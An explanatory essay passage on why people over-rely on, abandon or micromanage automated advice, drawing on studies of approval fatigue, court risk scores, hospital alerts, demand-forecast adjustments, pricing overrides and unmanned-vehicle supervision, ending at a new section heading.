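Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. People stop hearing a clock tick, and they may stop reading a warning that looks the same every time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) attributes approval fatigue to the repeated prompts that users must approve before an agent can continue. It is a position paper that relies on earlier research, including users' self-reports.

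The closest measurement of habituation is Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, in which testers who had already seen many prompts caught fewer of the commands. Habituation could explain part of this, but so could tiredness, the rarity of dangerous commands or differences between the testers. An experimenter could isolate habituation by changing only the prompt's appearance partway through. If people then caught more dangerous commands, the familiar appearance was probably part of the problem.

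### How error-free use feeds on itself

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model that combines several of these causes. In this model, a person's tendency to pay less attention to an automated system depends on characteristics of the person, such as how much they trust automation, and of the system, such as how reliable and consistent it is. Whether this tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation, especially on how many other tasks the person has to attend to.

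An inattentive person may not look at the information that would expose an error, or may look at it without taking it in. If the system is right, nothing bad happens, so the person has less reason to pay attention next time and becomes more inattentive. If the system fails and the person notices, they trust it less and start paying attention again.

The model therefore implies that attention fades while people notice no errors and recovers after they notice one. But people who pay less attention notice fewer errors, so their attention has fewer chances to recover. In the earlier example with a 4% error rate, someone who checks every output finds an error about once in 42 uses, while someone who checks a tenth of them finds one about once in 417.

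An experiment with doctors supports the link between trust and reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors each make 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own first answer, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. The experimenters did not assign trust levels, so the more trusting doctors may also have been less sure of their own diagnoses.

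Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. But they don't specify in their model how quickly attention should fade, or how long a system must run without errors before less checking is justified. A long run with no observed errors is evidence that a system is reliable, provided the person would have noticed any errors.

### Workload, time targets and blame

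By raising the workload, an employer can reduce checking without telling anyone to check less. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to handle 60 cases. A full check takes 12 minutes and a glance takes two, so the reviewer can fully check at most 36 cases, or 60%, and glance at the rest. If the daily target rises to 80 cases, the maximum falls to 32, or 40%, even if the reviewer is just as conscientious as before.

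AI can quickly create this problem because it increases the amount of work to review. The payments company Stripe has a coding system that produces more than 1,300 pull requests a week, according to an InfoQ report cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about eight people working full time. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's users have to judge its steps while pursuing their own goals, and that the steps arrive faster than users can meaningfully review them. Parasuraman and Manzey considered this competition for attention very important.

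The person who checks may also bear little of the loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models the worker's interests separately from the institution's, which can favour different amounts of checking. In the clerk's example, a check at a 5% error rate saves the company $6. But if a $200 error costs the clerk only $10, the check saves the clerk $0.30 and still costs $2 of time. If the company also rewards speed, the clerk has another reason to skip a check that the company would want.

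People may not act on errors they suspect if they are blamed more for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly agreeing with it. Suppose a reviewer wants only to avoid blame, and the employer punishes a wrong override four times as severely as a wrong agreement. The reviewer should then override only if the advice is more than 80% likely to be wrong. If a check leaves the reviewer 70% sure that the advice is wrong, agreeing is still safer for the reviewer, though probably worse for the employer. The check doesn't change the decision, and a reviewer who expects this has little reason to check.

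A judge could face this kind of pressure. If the judge releases a defendant with a high risk score and the defendant commits a crime, the score is obvious evidence against the judge. If the score was low, the judge can cite it as a defence. An employer could also create the opposite pressure by mainly punishing people for approving the system's mistakes. Reviewers would then have reason to check more, and perhaps to override good advice.

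### Telling the explanations apart

These causes can operate together, and all of them can raise the acceptance rate. But they respond to different changes.

| Explanation | What should bring back checking or improve the catch rate |
|---|---|
| Checks aren't worth their cost | Higher stakes or easier checks |
| People underestimate the error rate | Evidence of the errors they missed |
| Attention fades | A break or a change of task |
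| Errors are rare | More frequent errors |
| Warnings have become familiar | A new appearance for the warning |
| Workload or blame discourages objections | Lower targets or more equal blame |

A low overall catch rate could mean that people have decided most checks aren't worth making, or that their attention has faded. Recording whether they open the evidence, as well as whether they catch the error, would help distinguish the two. People who have decided to check less should open the evidence less often but find as many errors as before in the cases they examine. If their attention has faded, they may open the evidence just as often and find fewer errors in it.

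Response times can also help show how carefully people are checking. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, responses leading up to a missed rare target were 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a detected one, which suggests haste. But in the study by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds had wandered were slightly slower to report correctly that no target was there, so a slow response doesn't prove that someone checked carefully.

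Feedback can reveal whether people check too little because they underestimate the error rate or because errors really are rare. If they underestimate it, seeing the errors they missed should make them more careful. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming how rare they were. Feedback may therefore help people who underestimate the error rate but make people less alert when errors really are rare. An experimenter could test this by asking participants to estimate the error rate before giving them feedback.

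Raising the stakes can show whether people are weighing what they could gain or lose, or mainly responding to rarity. When rarer targets earned larger rewards in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity still affected performance more than reward did, although the unequal rewards helped people find the rare targets. This suggests that people take stakes into account but don't fully compensate for rarity. Laboratory rewards are small, however, and a doctor might respond more strongly to a patient's safety.

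Breaks can help test whether people stop checking because their attention fades, since a rest doesn't change the error rate or the value of a check. Zhang and colleagues spread the work over shorter sessions, but their groups were too small to give a clear answer. A larger experiment could vary breaks and stakes separately. If breaks restored the share of errors people caught and higher stakes did not, the cause would more likely be fading attention than a decision that checking isn't worthwhile.

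Pressure from an employer is harder to detect, because a reviewer may spot an error and approve it anyway. An experimenter could ask reviewers for both an official decision and a judgement that no manager would see. If reviewers privately identified errors that they officially approved, the problem would lie in the targets or the blame, and reminders to pay attention would not help.

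## Why do some people stop using the advice?

Some people stop using a system's advice and, after months or years, decide much as they did before the system arrived. The longest records of this come from American courts, where judges used risk scores well before today's AI. These scores are simple statistical tools: an official adds up points on a form, and the total puts the defendant in a risk category. The records show how people respond to such advice over many years, but they are a poor guide to how people would treat better advice.

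### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky had some form of risk score for bail from the 1970s, but judges used it inconsistently. A law that took effect in June 2011 required them to consider it. The law also made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could still override that default.

Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, analysed more than one million criminal cases and found that a law significantly changed how judges set bail, but that the changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. In the first months, the share of defendants who were released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, four and a half years after the law took effect.

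The overall release rate changed less. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that it rose only from 63% to 67% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, counting those who paid bail. Many of the people judges now released without bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway. Within a couple of years, the rate had fallen below 63%.

A return to old habits can't alone explain that last figure, because the rate should then have returned to about 63% and stayed there. Something else must have pushed it down, such as higher bail amounts or a change in the kinds of people the police arrested, and this may also explain part of the fall in release without bail. Kentucky also replaced the score in 2013 with a different one, the Public Safety Assessment, so judges in 2016 were not ignoring the same advice that judges had followed in 2011.

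Judges also varied widely around the statewide average. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others almost none. The median judge released 37% this way, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. Judges who never followed the recommendation can't have contributed to the decline. It could come from a minority of judges who followed the recommendation at first and then stopped, from a small shift among many judges, or from judges who took office after the law changed.

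The law gave judges a recommendation as well as a score, and the recommendation seems to have had its own effect. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 and found that changing the recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the prediction stayed the same. Albright attributes this to incentives. As Stevenson and Doleac point out, voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless. A recommendation to release gives the judge some protection from blame. If the recommendation worked mainly by offering this protection, its effect could have faded once the reform was no longer news, even if no judge had changed their mind about the score.

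Such a decline isn't inevitable. New Jersey introduced risk scores as part of a wider bail reform, and its jail population fell sharply. The governor appoints the state's judges, and two successive governors championed the reform. But the reform also made many other changes, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the scores caused.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whose sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score was low enough, an official ticked a box on the judge's cover sheet recommending an alternative, such as probation or a shorter jail term. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people who scored just low enough for the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who just missed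 it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise nearly alike, so the recommendation probably caused the difference.

The score's influence then seems to have declined. The difference at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative punishment fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the later years of the records, which run to 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that novelty and training drew attention to the score at first, or that judges tried it and did not find it useful.

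The decline has other possible explanations. In July 2004, Virginia raised the cut-off by three points, so the low-risk group came to include slightly riskier people. Judges might have been less willing to spare them jail even if they gave the score as much weight as before. But the change affected few defendants, so it probably explains little of the decline. Prosecutors may matter more, because most convictions come from guilty pleas, and many plea agreements fix the sentence before the judge sees the case. Only about 70% of apparently eligible defendants had a score. Some of the rest were probably ineligible, but officials were also less likely to fill in the form when a plea agreement had already settled the sentence, and without the form the judge had no advice to follow or ignore.

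The evidence for the decline is also preliminary, because it comes from the 2019 working paper. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) still report that judges responded to the score and departed from it in systematic ways. But its *Online Appendix*, which repeats many of the other analyses with different assumptions, includes no analysis of how use changed over time.

### Advice that serves a different aim

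One of these systematic departures concerned young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison added only nine. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, partly because they consider young people less responsible for their actions. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive an alternative punishment. The appendix figures imply that their sentences were about 23% shorter.

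In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, strict obedience to the score would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points because some judges departed from the score. The score predicted whether someone would be convicted of another felony, and a judge could accept that prediction but still think an immature 19-year-old deserved a lighter sentence. Under-reliance is usually defined as rejecting correct advice, which doesn't fit such a case well because the prediction may be correct even if the recommendation is wrong for the judge's purposes.

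Other departures are harder to defend. Among higher-risk defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant an alternative punishment to Black defendants than to white ones. There is also little sign that judges departed from the score when it was mistaken. Stevenson and Doleac built a second prediction model and found that its risk estimates did not help predict when judges would depart from the official score, but this is a weak test because their model used much of the same information as the official one.

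Judges also had reason to give the score little weight. In pairs where one person went on to reoffend and the other didn't, the score ranked the reoffender as riskier about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A more complex model with more information reached only 59%. But judges probably didn't learn from experience how weak the score was. Even with perfect records, a judge would need to compare about 300 such pairs to have an 80% chance of telling the score from a coin toss, and nobody can observe what people in prison would have done if they had been free.

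Some judges rejected the score on principle, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% said they relied mainly on judicial experience.

*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) traces pretrial officers' overrides of risk scores to personal, professional and organisational causes. These officers work with the scores before a case reaches the judge. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines judges in large urban courts, who often have unmanageable caseloads and too little information about each defendant. A judge with five minutes per case has a reason to rely on the score, but fear of a public outcry is a reason to ignore a recommendation to release. Some judges in a court could therefore accept the scores by rote while others in the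 same court stop using them.

### Hospital alerts

A judge can leave a risk score unread in the file, but a doctor usually has to respond to an alert before continuing. Doctors who no longer find alerts useful tend to dismiss them, and may eventually do so without reading them. Researchers call this alert fatigue. It could be habituation, or doctors could be receiving too many alerts at once to pick out the useful ones.

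Embi and Leonard tested the first explanation in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, published in 2012. For 36 weeks they followed 178 physicians who received an alert whenever a patient might qualify for a clinical trial. The physicians' response rate fell gradually but was still between 30% and 40% at the end. The result may not apply to safety warnings. Ignoring a trial alert rarely harms the patient, so physicians may have felt free to do so.

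*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found more support for the second explanation. It used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. The study found no decline over time in acceptance of newly introduced reminders, and no clear difference when clinicians saw more patients.

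The two studies suggest that people can become less responsive to an alert as it grows familiar, though this doesn't always happen, and that the number of competing alerts also matters. If a hospital kept adding alerts, override rates could therefore rise for years because of that change to the product, even if its doctors would have treated any single alert as they always had.

A high override rate also doesn't show whether doctors are wrong to dismiss the alerts. Doctors who close every alert unread have an override rate of 100%, but whether that is a mistake depends partly on how common the condition is. In the earlier example, an alert fires 108 times among 1,000 patients and is right nine times. If reading an alert takes 20 seconds, reading all 108 takes 36 minutes, or four minutes for each patient found to have the condition. That is worth the time if the condition is serious, so a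 doctor who closes them all unread is making a mistake. If the condition were 100 times rarer and the alert otherwise the same, doctors would have to read for more than six hours to find one patient, and might do more good by spending the time on something else.

### Why people don't come back

Someone who abandons a system stops collecting evidence about it. Jerker Denrell and James March called this problem the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

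Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and its users, working alone, are right 70% of the time. Each user tries it on five cases and gives it up if it makes two or more mistakes. About 26% of users will abandon a system that is more accurate than they are. Their decision is understandable, since the system was right in at most three of the five cases they saw. But they won't find out that they were unlucky, because they have stopped using it.

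The opposite mistake, continuing to use a poor system, is easier to correct. If the system is right only 60% of the time, about 34% of users will see no more than one mistake in the first five cases and keep using it. They will then see more of its mistakes and can change their minds. Because early bad luck can make people abandon a system permanently, while early good luck usually only prolongs the trial, a group of users can become too pessimistic about a system even if each of them learns sensibly from what they see.

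The effect is weaker when people can learn about a system without using it, for example from colleagues or published tests. It is also weaker when the advice stays on the screen and the right answer soon becomes known, because even people who ignore the advice can see whether it was right. Doctors who close alerts unread don't get this information, so they may not notice if the hospital removes most of the false alerts.

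Judges deciding on bail have a similar problem, because only their mistaken releases come to light. Stevenson reports that in Kentucky, missed court dates and crimes before trial increased along with releases. Judges who followed the recommendation to release would have seen some of these failures, but those who ignored it would not have found out which of their detentions were unnecessary. Experience could therefore have pushed judges away from the recommendation whether or not it was good.

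People may be slow to regain trust even if they keep seeing the advice. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues showed people images made of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, for just over a second each and asked which color there was more of. An automated aid recommended an answer each time. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others. Participants rated their trust in the aid after every ten images, but nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right.

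Trust fell in both groups, and it kept falling among the people with the improving aid even as the aid became perfect. Another 49 people then used an aid that was right 70% of the time at first and perfect by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose as the aid improved, then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that the early experience of the group whose aid started at 50% may have been too poor for trust to recover, since being right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance.

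The participants kept seeing every recommendation, so the hot stove effect can't fully explain the result. They may not have noticed that the aid had improved, because they received no feedback and the images were hard to judge. With feedback, trust might have recovered much sooner. In both experiments, trust followed the aid's accuracy more closely when people were more confident in their own ability, perhaps because they felt better able to judge the aid.

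Changes in trust also did not always match changes in use. In the group whose trust fell as the aid improved, accuracy on the task rose, so these people were probably still following much of the advice. The group that started at 70% trusted the aid more over time but got only 80% to 85% of answers right, even in the blocks where the aid was perfect. Since every wrong answer in those blocks meant rejecting correct advice, these people rejected at least 15% of the aid's correct recommendations. Researchers who measured only trust would have missed this under-reliance, and might have concluded that the first group had abandoned the aid.

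### Are people becoming less willing to delegate to AI?

Most of this evidence concerns older or simpler systems. *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI* covers newer ones and reports a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, who were questioned six times over ten months. Participants became less willing to hand tasks to AI or share information with it. The decline was pronounced for personal tasks, but willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

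People may have learned that AI was good enough for a work email but not for a letter to a friend, or decided that some things are worth writing themselves however good the AI is. A general change of mood could also be the cause. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Someone who read a lot of bad news about AI might become less willing to delegate to it, even without having had a bad experience with it.

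Comparing users with non-users would help to separate these explanations. If willingness fell just as much among people who had never used AI, experience of using it could not be the reason. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave5 Survey*, a questionnaire from a German research institute, probably belongs to the same survey, since both have six waves, two months apart. It includes questions for people who still don't use AI, so the comparison may be possible.

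People may be handing AI fewer whole tasks even as they use it more often. In polls reported in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally rose in every age group between April and November 2025, including from 36% to 50% among those aged 60 and over. People may also accept AI's help with some decisions and not others. In a 2026 survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. Resistance to a court risk score may therefore have more to do with the kind of decision than with the quality of the score.

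### When is it reasonable to stop?

People are right to stop using the advice if it makes their decisions worse by the standards they are supposed to apply, or improves them too little to be worth the effort. A system that makes more mistakes than the person using it can still improve that person's decisions, because the two may make different mistakes.

Suppose a person gets 80% of yes-or-no decisions right, a system gets 70% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 380 times, and the person will be right in 240 of these and the system in 140. If the person takes a second look at every disagreement and then chooses correctly 75% of the time, they get 285 of the 380 right instead of 240. Their overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84.5%, even though the system is less accurate than they are. But second looks take time, and they only help if the person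 chooses correctly in more than 63% of them. If disagreements only confuse the person, or the system makes the same mistakes as the person, it is better to ignore the system.

Stopping is also justified only while the reason for it remains true. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time has stopped using a system that was right 60% of the time. They have 1,000 decisions left to make and think there is a 10% chance that an update has raised the system's accuracy to 95%. If they follow its advice for another 20 cases and it hasn't improved, they will make about two more wrong decisions than they would have made alone. If it has improved, switching to it will gain them about 250 correct decisions. The trial is well worth making even though improvement is unlikely. They could avoid most of the risk by making their own decisions in those 20 cases and comparing them with the advice afterwards,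 provided they can find out which decisions were right.

A person who never makes such a comparison may start ignoring the advice for a good reason and continue out of habit. Doctors who dismiss an alert because it is usually false should dismiss it less often after the hospital has fixed it and told them so. If they keep closing it as quickly as before, the false alarms are no longer the reason. The Virginia judges' leniency toward young people is different, because more accurate predictions of reoffending would not remove their reason for it.

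## When does close supervision become micromanagement?

People who abandon a system lose its advice, while people who micromanage it keep the advice but waste effort on correcting it. An override takes time, can delay the decision and may replace good advice with bad. It is worth making when

p × G > (1 − p) × H + c

An override breaks even when p = (H + c) / (G + H), where p is the chance that it improves the decision, G is the gain if it does, H is the harm if it makes the decision worse, and c is the loss from the time and delay. The break-even value of p may be far from 50%.

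Suppose Ana and Ben both override a shop's automatic stock orders, and each override takes $5 of their time. Ana raises an order when she suspects the system has missed a local event. If she is right, she prevents an empty shelf that would have cost $200, and if she is wrong, the surplus stock costs $40. Ben makes small changes to routine orders, and each change gains or loses $20.

| | Ana | Ben |
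|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides that were right | 40 | 60 |
| Gains minus losses | $5,600 | $400 |
| Cost of time | $500 | $500 |
| Net result | $5,100 gain | $100 loss |

Ana's overrides are wrong more often than right, but they do more good than harm overall because she makes them in cases where the system's mistakes are serious. Her overrides would break even if only 19% of them were right, compared with 62.5% for Ben's.

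The time Ana spends on orders she leaves alone also counts. If she has to study 1,000 orders, at $5 each, to find the 100 she changes, her net gain falls to $600. If she has to study more than 1,120, she loses money and is micromanaging, even though her overrides are as good as before.

### Adjusting sales forecasts by hand

Some of the most detailed records of overrides come from companies that forecast demand for their products. Software projects past sales forward, and planners raise or lower the result if they know about something the software doesn't account for, such as a coming promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Planners also got the direction wrong more often when they raised a forecast, which suggests optimism.

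*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives these figures for three manufacturers. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Average error before | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error after | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error before | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error after | 17.6% | 15.7% |
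| Wrong direction | 34% | 28% |

Upward adjustments raised the average error by more than ten points but slightly lowered the median error, so a minority of very bad adjustments must have caused most of the increase. The measure also exaggerates the contrast between upward and downward adjustments because it gives more weight to forecasts that are too high. A planner who forecasts 50 sales when the company makes 100 has an error of 50%, but one who forecasts 100 when it makes 50 has an error of 100%. The share of adjustments made in the wrong direction doesn't have this problem, and it differs by only six points between the two groups.

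The size of the adjustment mattered too. Among upward adjustments, 74% of the larger ones were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that planners need nerve to make a large change, so they tend to make one only when they have a good reason. Small changes can't improve a forecast much, but they still take time. One of the companies, a drug manufacturer, held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

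Overall, adjustments at the three manufacturers reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments, but that figure seems to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. The 2006 figures imply that leaving the raised forecasts as the software made them would have brought the improvement across both groups to about nine points. That is still much better than 3.6, although a ban would also have blocked the upward adjustments that helped.

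The results looked far worse at the fourth company, a retailer, where planners' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But these planners were often trying to estimate a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out of stock. Forecasts that were usually too high may have served that purpose, much as the Virginia judges' departures from the risk score served an aim that wasn't part of the score. However, the retailer had never worked out how much spare stock was worth holding, so nobody knew whether the adjustments paid off.

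More recent evidence is also mixed. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of products.

### Overriding prices and stock orders

These forecasting studies compare the accuracy of forecasts before and after people adjusted them, but accuracy is only a rough guide to profit, which field experiments can measure directly. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets discounts each week, and category managers can replace them with deeper ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested the effect of these overrides. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

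In the first experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, the researchers selected overrides that a company measure predicted would do badly and blocked some of them. Blocking them raised profits. In the second experiment, which covered 650,000 products in eight countries, the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue fell and profits did not change significantly. Overrides that the measure predicted would do well had raised profits, so the complete ban blocked good decisions as well as bad ones.

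The managers followed fashion closely and could spot trends that were hard to turn into data. But they set the same discount for a product in every country, whereas the algorithm could adapt it to each market.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) describes a similar test at a chain selling car parts. Merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products. One likely reason is that a newer product has a short sales history, so a merchant may know things that the data don't yet reflect. A merchant who kept overriding the tool at the same rate throughout a product's life could therefore be helping at first and micromanaging later.

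An override can also become unnecessary because the system has learned from it. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, store managers improved on automatic stock orders by considering in-store handling costs and the extra sales from fuller shelves, which the system ignored. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had. Managers who keep making the same corrections after such an improvement may be correcting for something the system already takes into account.

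### Supervising several vehicles at once

In sales and pricing, an override mainly takes staff time and risks a worse decision. In faster work, supervision also takes attention away from other urgent tasks. Researchers at MIT studied this in a simulation where one person supervised several unmanned vehicles searching for targets. Software divided the work among the vehicles and proposed new schedules, which the operator could accept, change or reject. The vehicles kept following the last approved schedule, so the operator didn't have to respond to every proposal.

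In Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, the software prompted operators to consider a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning increased their workload and led to worse results. Operators who ignored the prompts and chose to replan rapidly also had more work, and their vehicles performed worse. If, for example, comparing two schedules takes 12 seconds, doing so every 30 seconds uses 40% of an operator's time, compared with 10% when done every two minutes.

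Clare, Maere and Cummings then let 29 operators change the interval with a dial (*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, 2012). Each operator completed three 15-minute missions, one each with the interval initially set to 30, 45 and 120 seconds. When the interval started at 120 seconds, 21 operators changed it, typically shortening it. Clare and colleagues suggest that boredom may have made them unwilling to wait. Operators found the fewest targets when the interval started at 30 seconds.

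How often operators replanned did not differ reliably between the three starting intervals, and neither did the share of time they were busy, so this experiment doesn't show that the operators who started at 30 seconds replanned too often. The frequent prompts may have done harm by interrupting them, even when they didn't replan. The 2010 experiment is therefore better evidence that excessive intervention itself is harmful.

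*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) describes a possible feedback loop. An operator who sees poor results trusts the software less and intervenes more. The extra work leaves less attention for the mission, so the operator makes worse decisions, which lead to worse results and even less trust. Clare also cites "neglect benevolence", the idea that a group of vehicles may do better if the operator leaves it alone long enough to settle into a plan.

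But in one of Clare's own comparisons, more intervention was associated with better results. Out of 60 missions of 20 minutes each, Clare compared the 11 that covered the most ground with the 26 that covered the least. Operators in the best missions asked for new schedules more often and sent the vehicles to more new areas, but they spent less time on each schedule, and their overall workload was not reliably higher. They were also less satisfied with the software's plans. This is only a correlation, and more skilful operators may have been both quicker and more critical.

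*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports an experiment that gives some support to the idea that scepticism helped. Frequent players of video games tended to trust the software too much, and those whom the researchers had primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. Counting interventions is therefore a poor way to identify micromanagement. An operator who quickly sends a vehicle to an unexplored area may be adding something the software lacks, while one who studies every small change to the schedule may add nothing.

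### Do people correct an AI more than a colleague?

If people corrected advice more heavily just because it came from an AI, some of their corrections would be wasted. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how the source of a recommendation affects corrections. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a recommended mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could also see which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, making the recommendation too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the recommendation came from a colleague or from an AI system, and each teacher then gave a mark.

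| Recommended mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague | Average distance from the fair mark, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. The raw difference was 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that it was 0.3 points, or 22%. For the lenient mark, the difference could easily be due to chance.

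The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left the harsh mark unchanged because it made the AI seem competent. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the source to fit the mark they had just given.

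The experiment provides no evidence that teachers over-corrected the AI, but it was not designed to detect micromanagement. Every recommended mark was three points off, so teachers had no chance to change a mark that was already right. Each teacher also marked only one exercise, so the experiment can't show whether people correct an AI more or less after months of using it.

### Why people intervene too much

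People may intervene to show that they are doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin describe planners who made tiny changes to forecasts, as if to leave their mark. A planner who approves every forecast unchanged may be making the best decisions, but a manager could reasonably question whether the planner is needed. People may also intervene because they fear being blamed for the system's mistakes.

People may also adjust forecasts because they want control. Adjusting a forecast feels like a skill, and people often expect skill and effort to give them more control over the result. This can lead them to believe that they can predict random movements in sales. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a related problem in an online fact-checking experiment, where people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident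 in their own information.

One memorable error may prompt a series of corrections. Fildes and Goodwin list a large error in the previous forecast among the reasons why planners adjust the next one. Whether this helps depends on whether errors persist. Suppose a forecast is always 10 units too high or 10 too low, at random, and a planner moves each new forecast 5 units to make up for the last error. Half the time the error shrinks to 5, and half the time it grows to 15. The average error is still 10, so the planner has gained nothing. If large errors do disproportionate harm, the adjustments have made things worse.

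If errors persist, reacting to the latest one makes sense. Fildes and colleagues (2006) found that the companies' forecasts typically gave too little weight to the latest error. Planners can therefore react too much to random errors and too little to persistent ones.

Feedback doesn't always stop needless corrections. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though the screen showed that their adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

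### Does control tighten over the years?

There is little evidence on whether people drift into micromanagement over months or years. The vehicle missions lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and the pricing experiments measured how overrides affected profits, not how managers' habits developed. The longest court records show judges returning to old habits rather than starting to correct a system more closely. Among coding-agent users, interruptions per turn rise with experience, but many of these interruptions may be useful.

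The forecasting records cover up to three years. When the manufacturers' planners had adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, 33% of their adjustments in the next period were also in the wrong direction, compared with 32% overall. They apparently learned little from the mistake in the short run, though some products may have been harder to predict. This is some evidence that a bad habit can persist, but not that it gets worse.

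### How constant approval becomes rote acceptance

An organisation that requires people to approve every step so that they supervise closely may get rote acceptance instead. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecast meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts they see early on. Later they tire, feel they have done enough to justify the meeting, and approve the rest with little scrutiny. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the lower catch rate among Anthropic's testers who had already seen many permission prompts.

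The same person can therefore micromanage some decisions and neglect others. Suppose a coding agent takes 200 steps in a day, ten of which could do serious damage, and a developer has 50 minutes to review them. She has 15 seconds per step if she must approve them all, but five minutes per step if she must approve only the ten dangerous ones. Reviewing fewer steps is safer only if someone can tell in advance which ones are dangerous, because nobody will check a dangerous step that was mistaken for a routine one.

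## What happens when features are added or the system enters a new domain?

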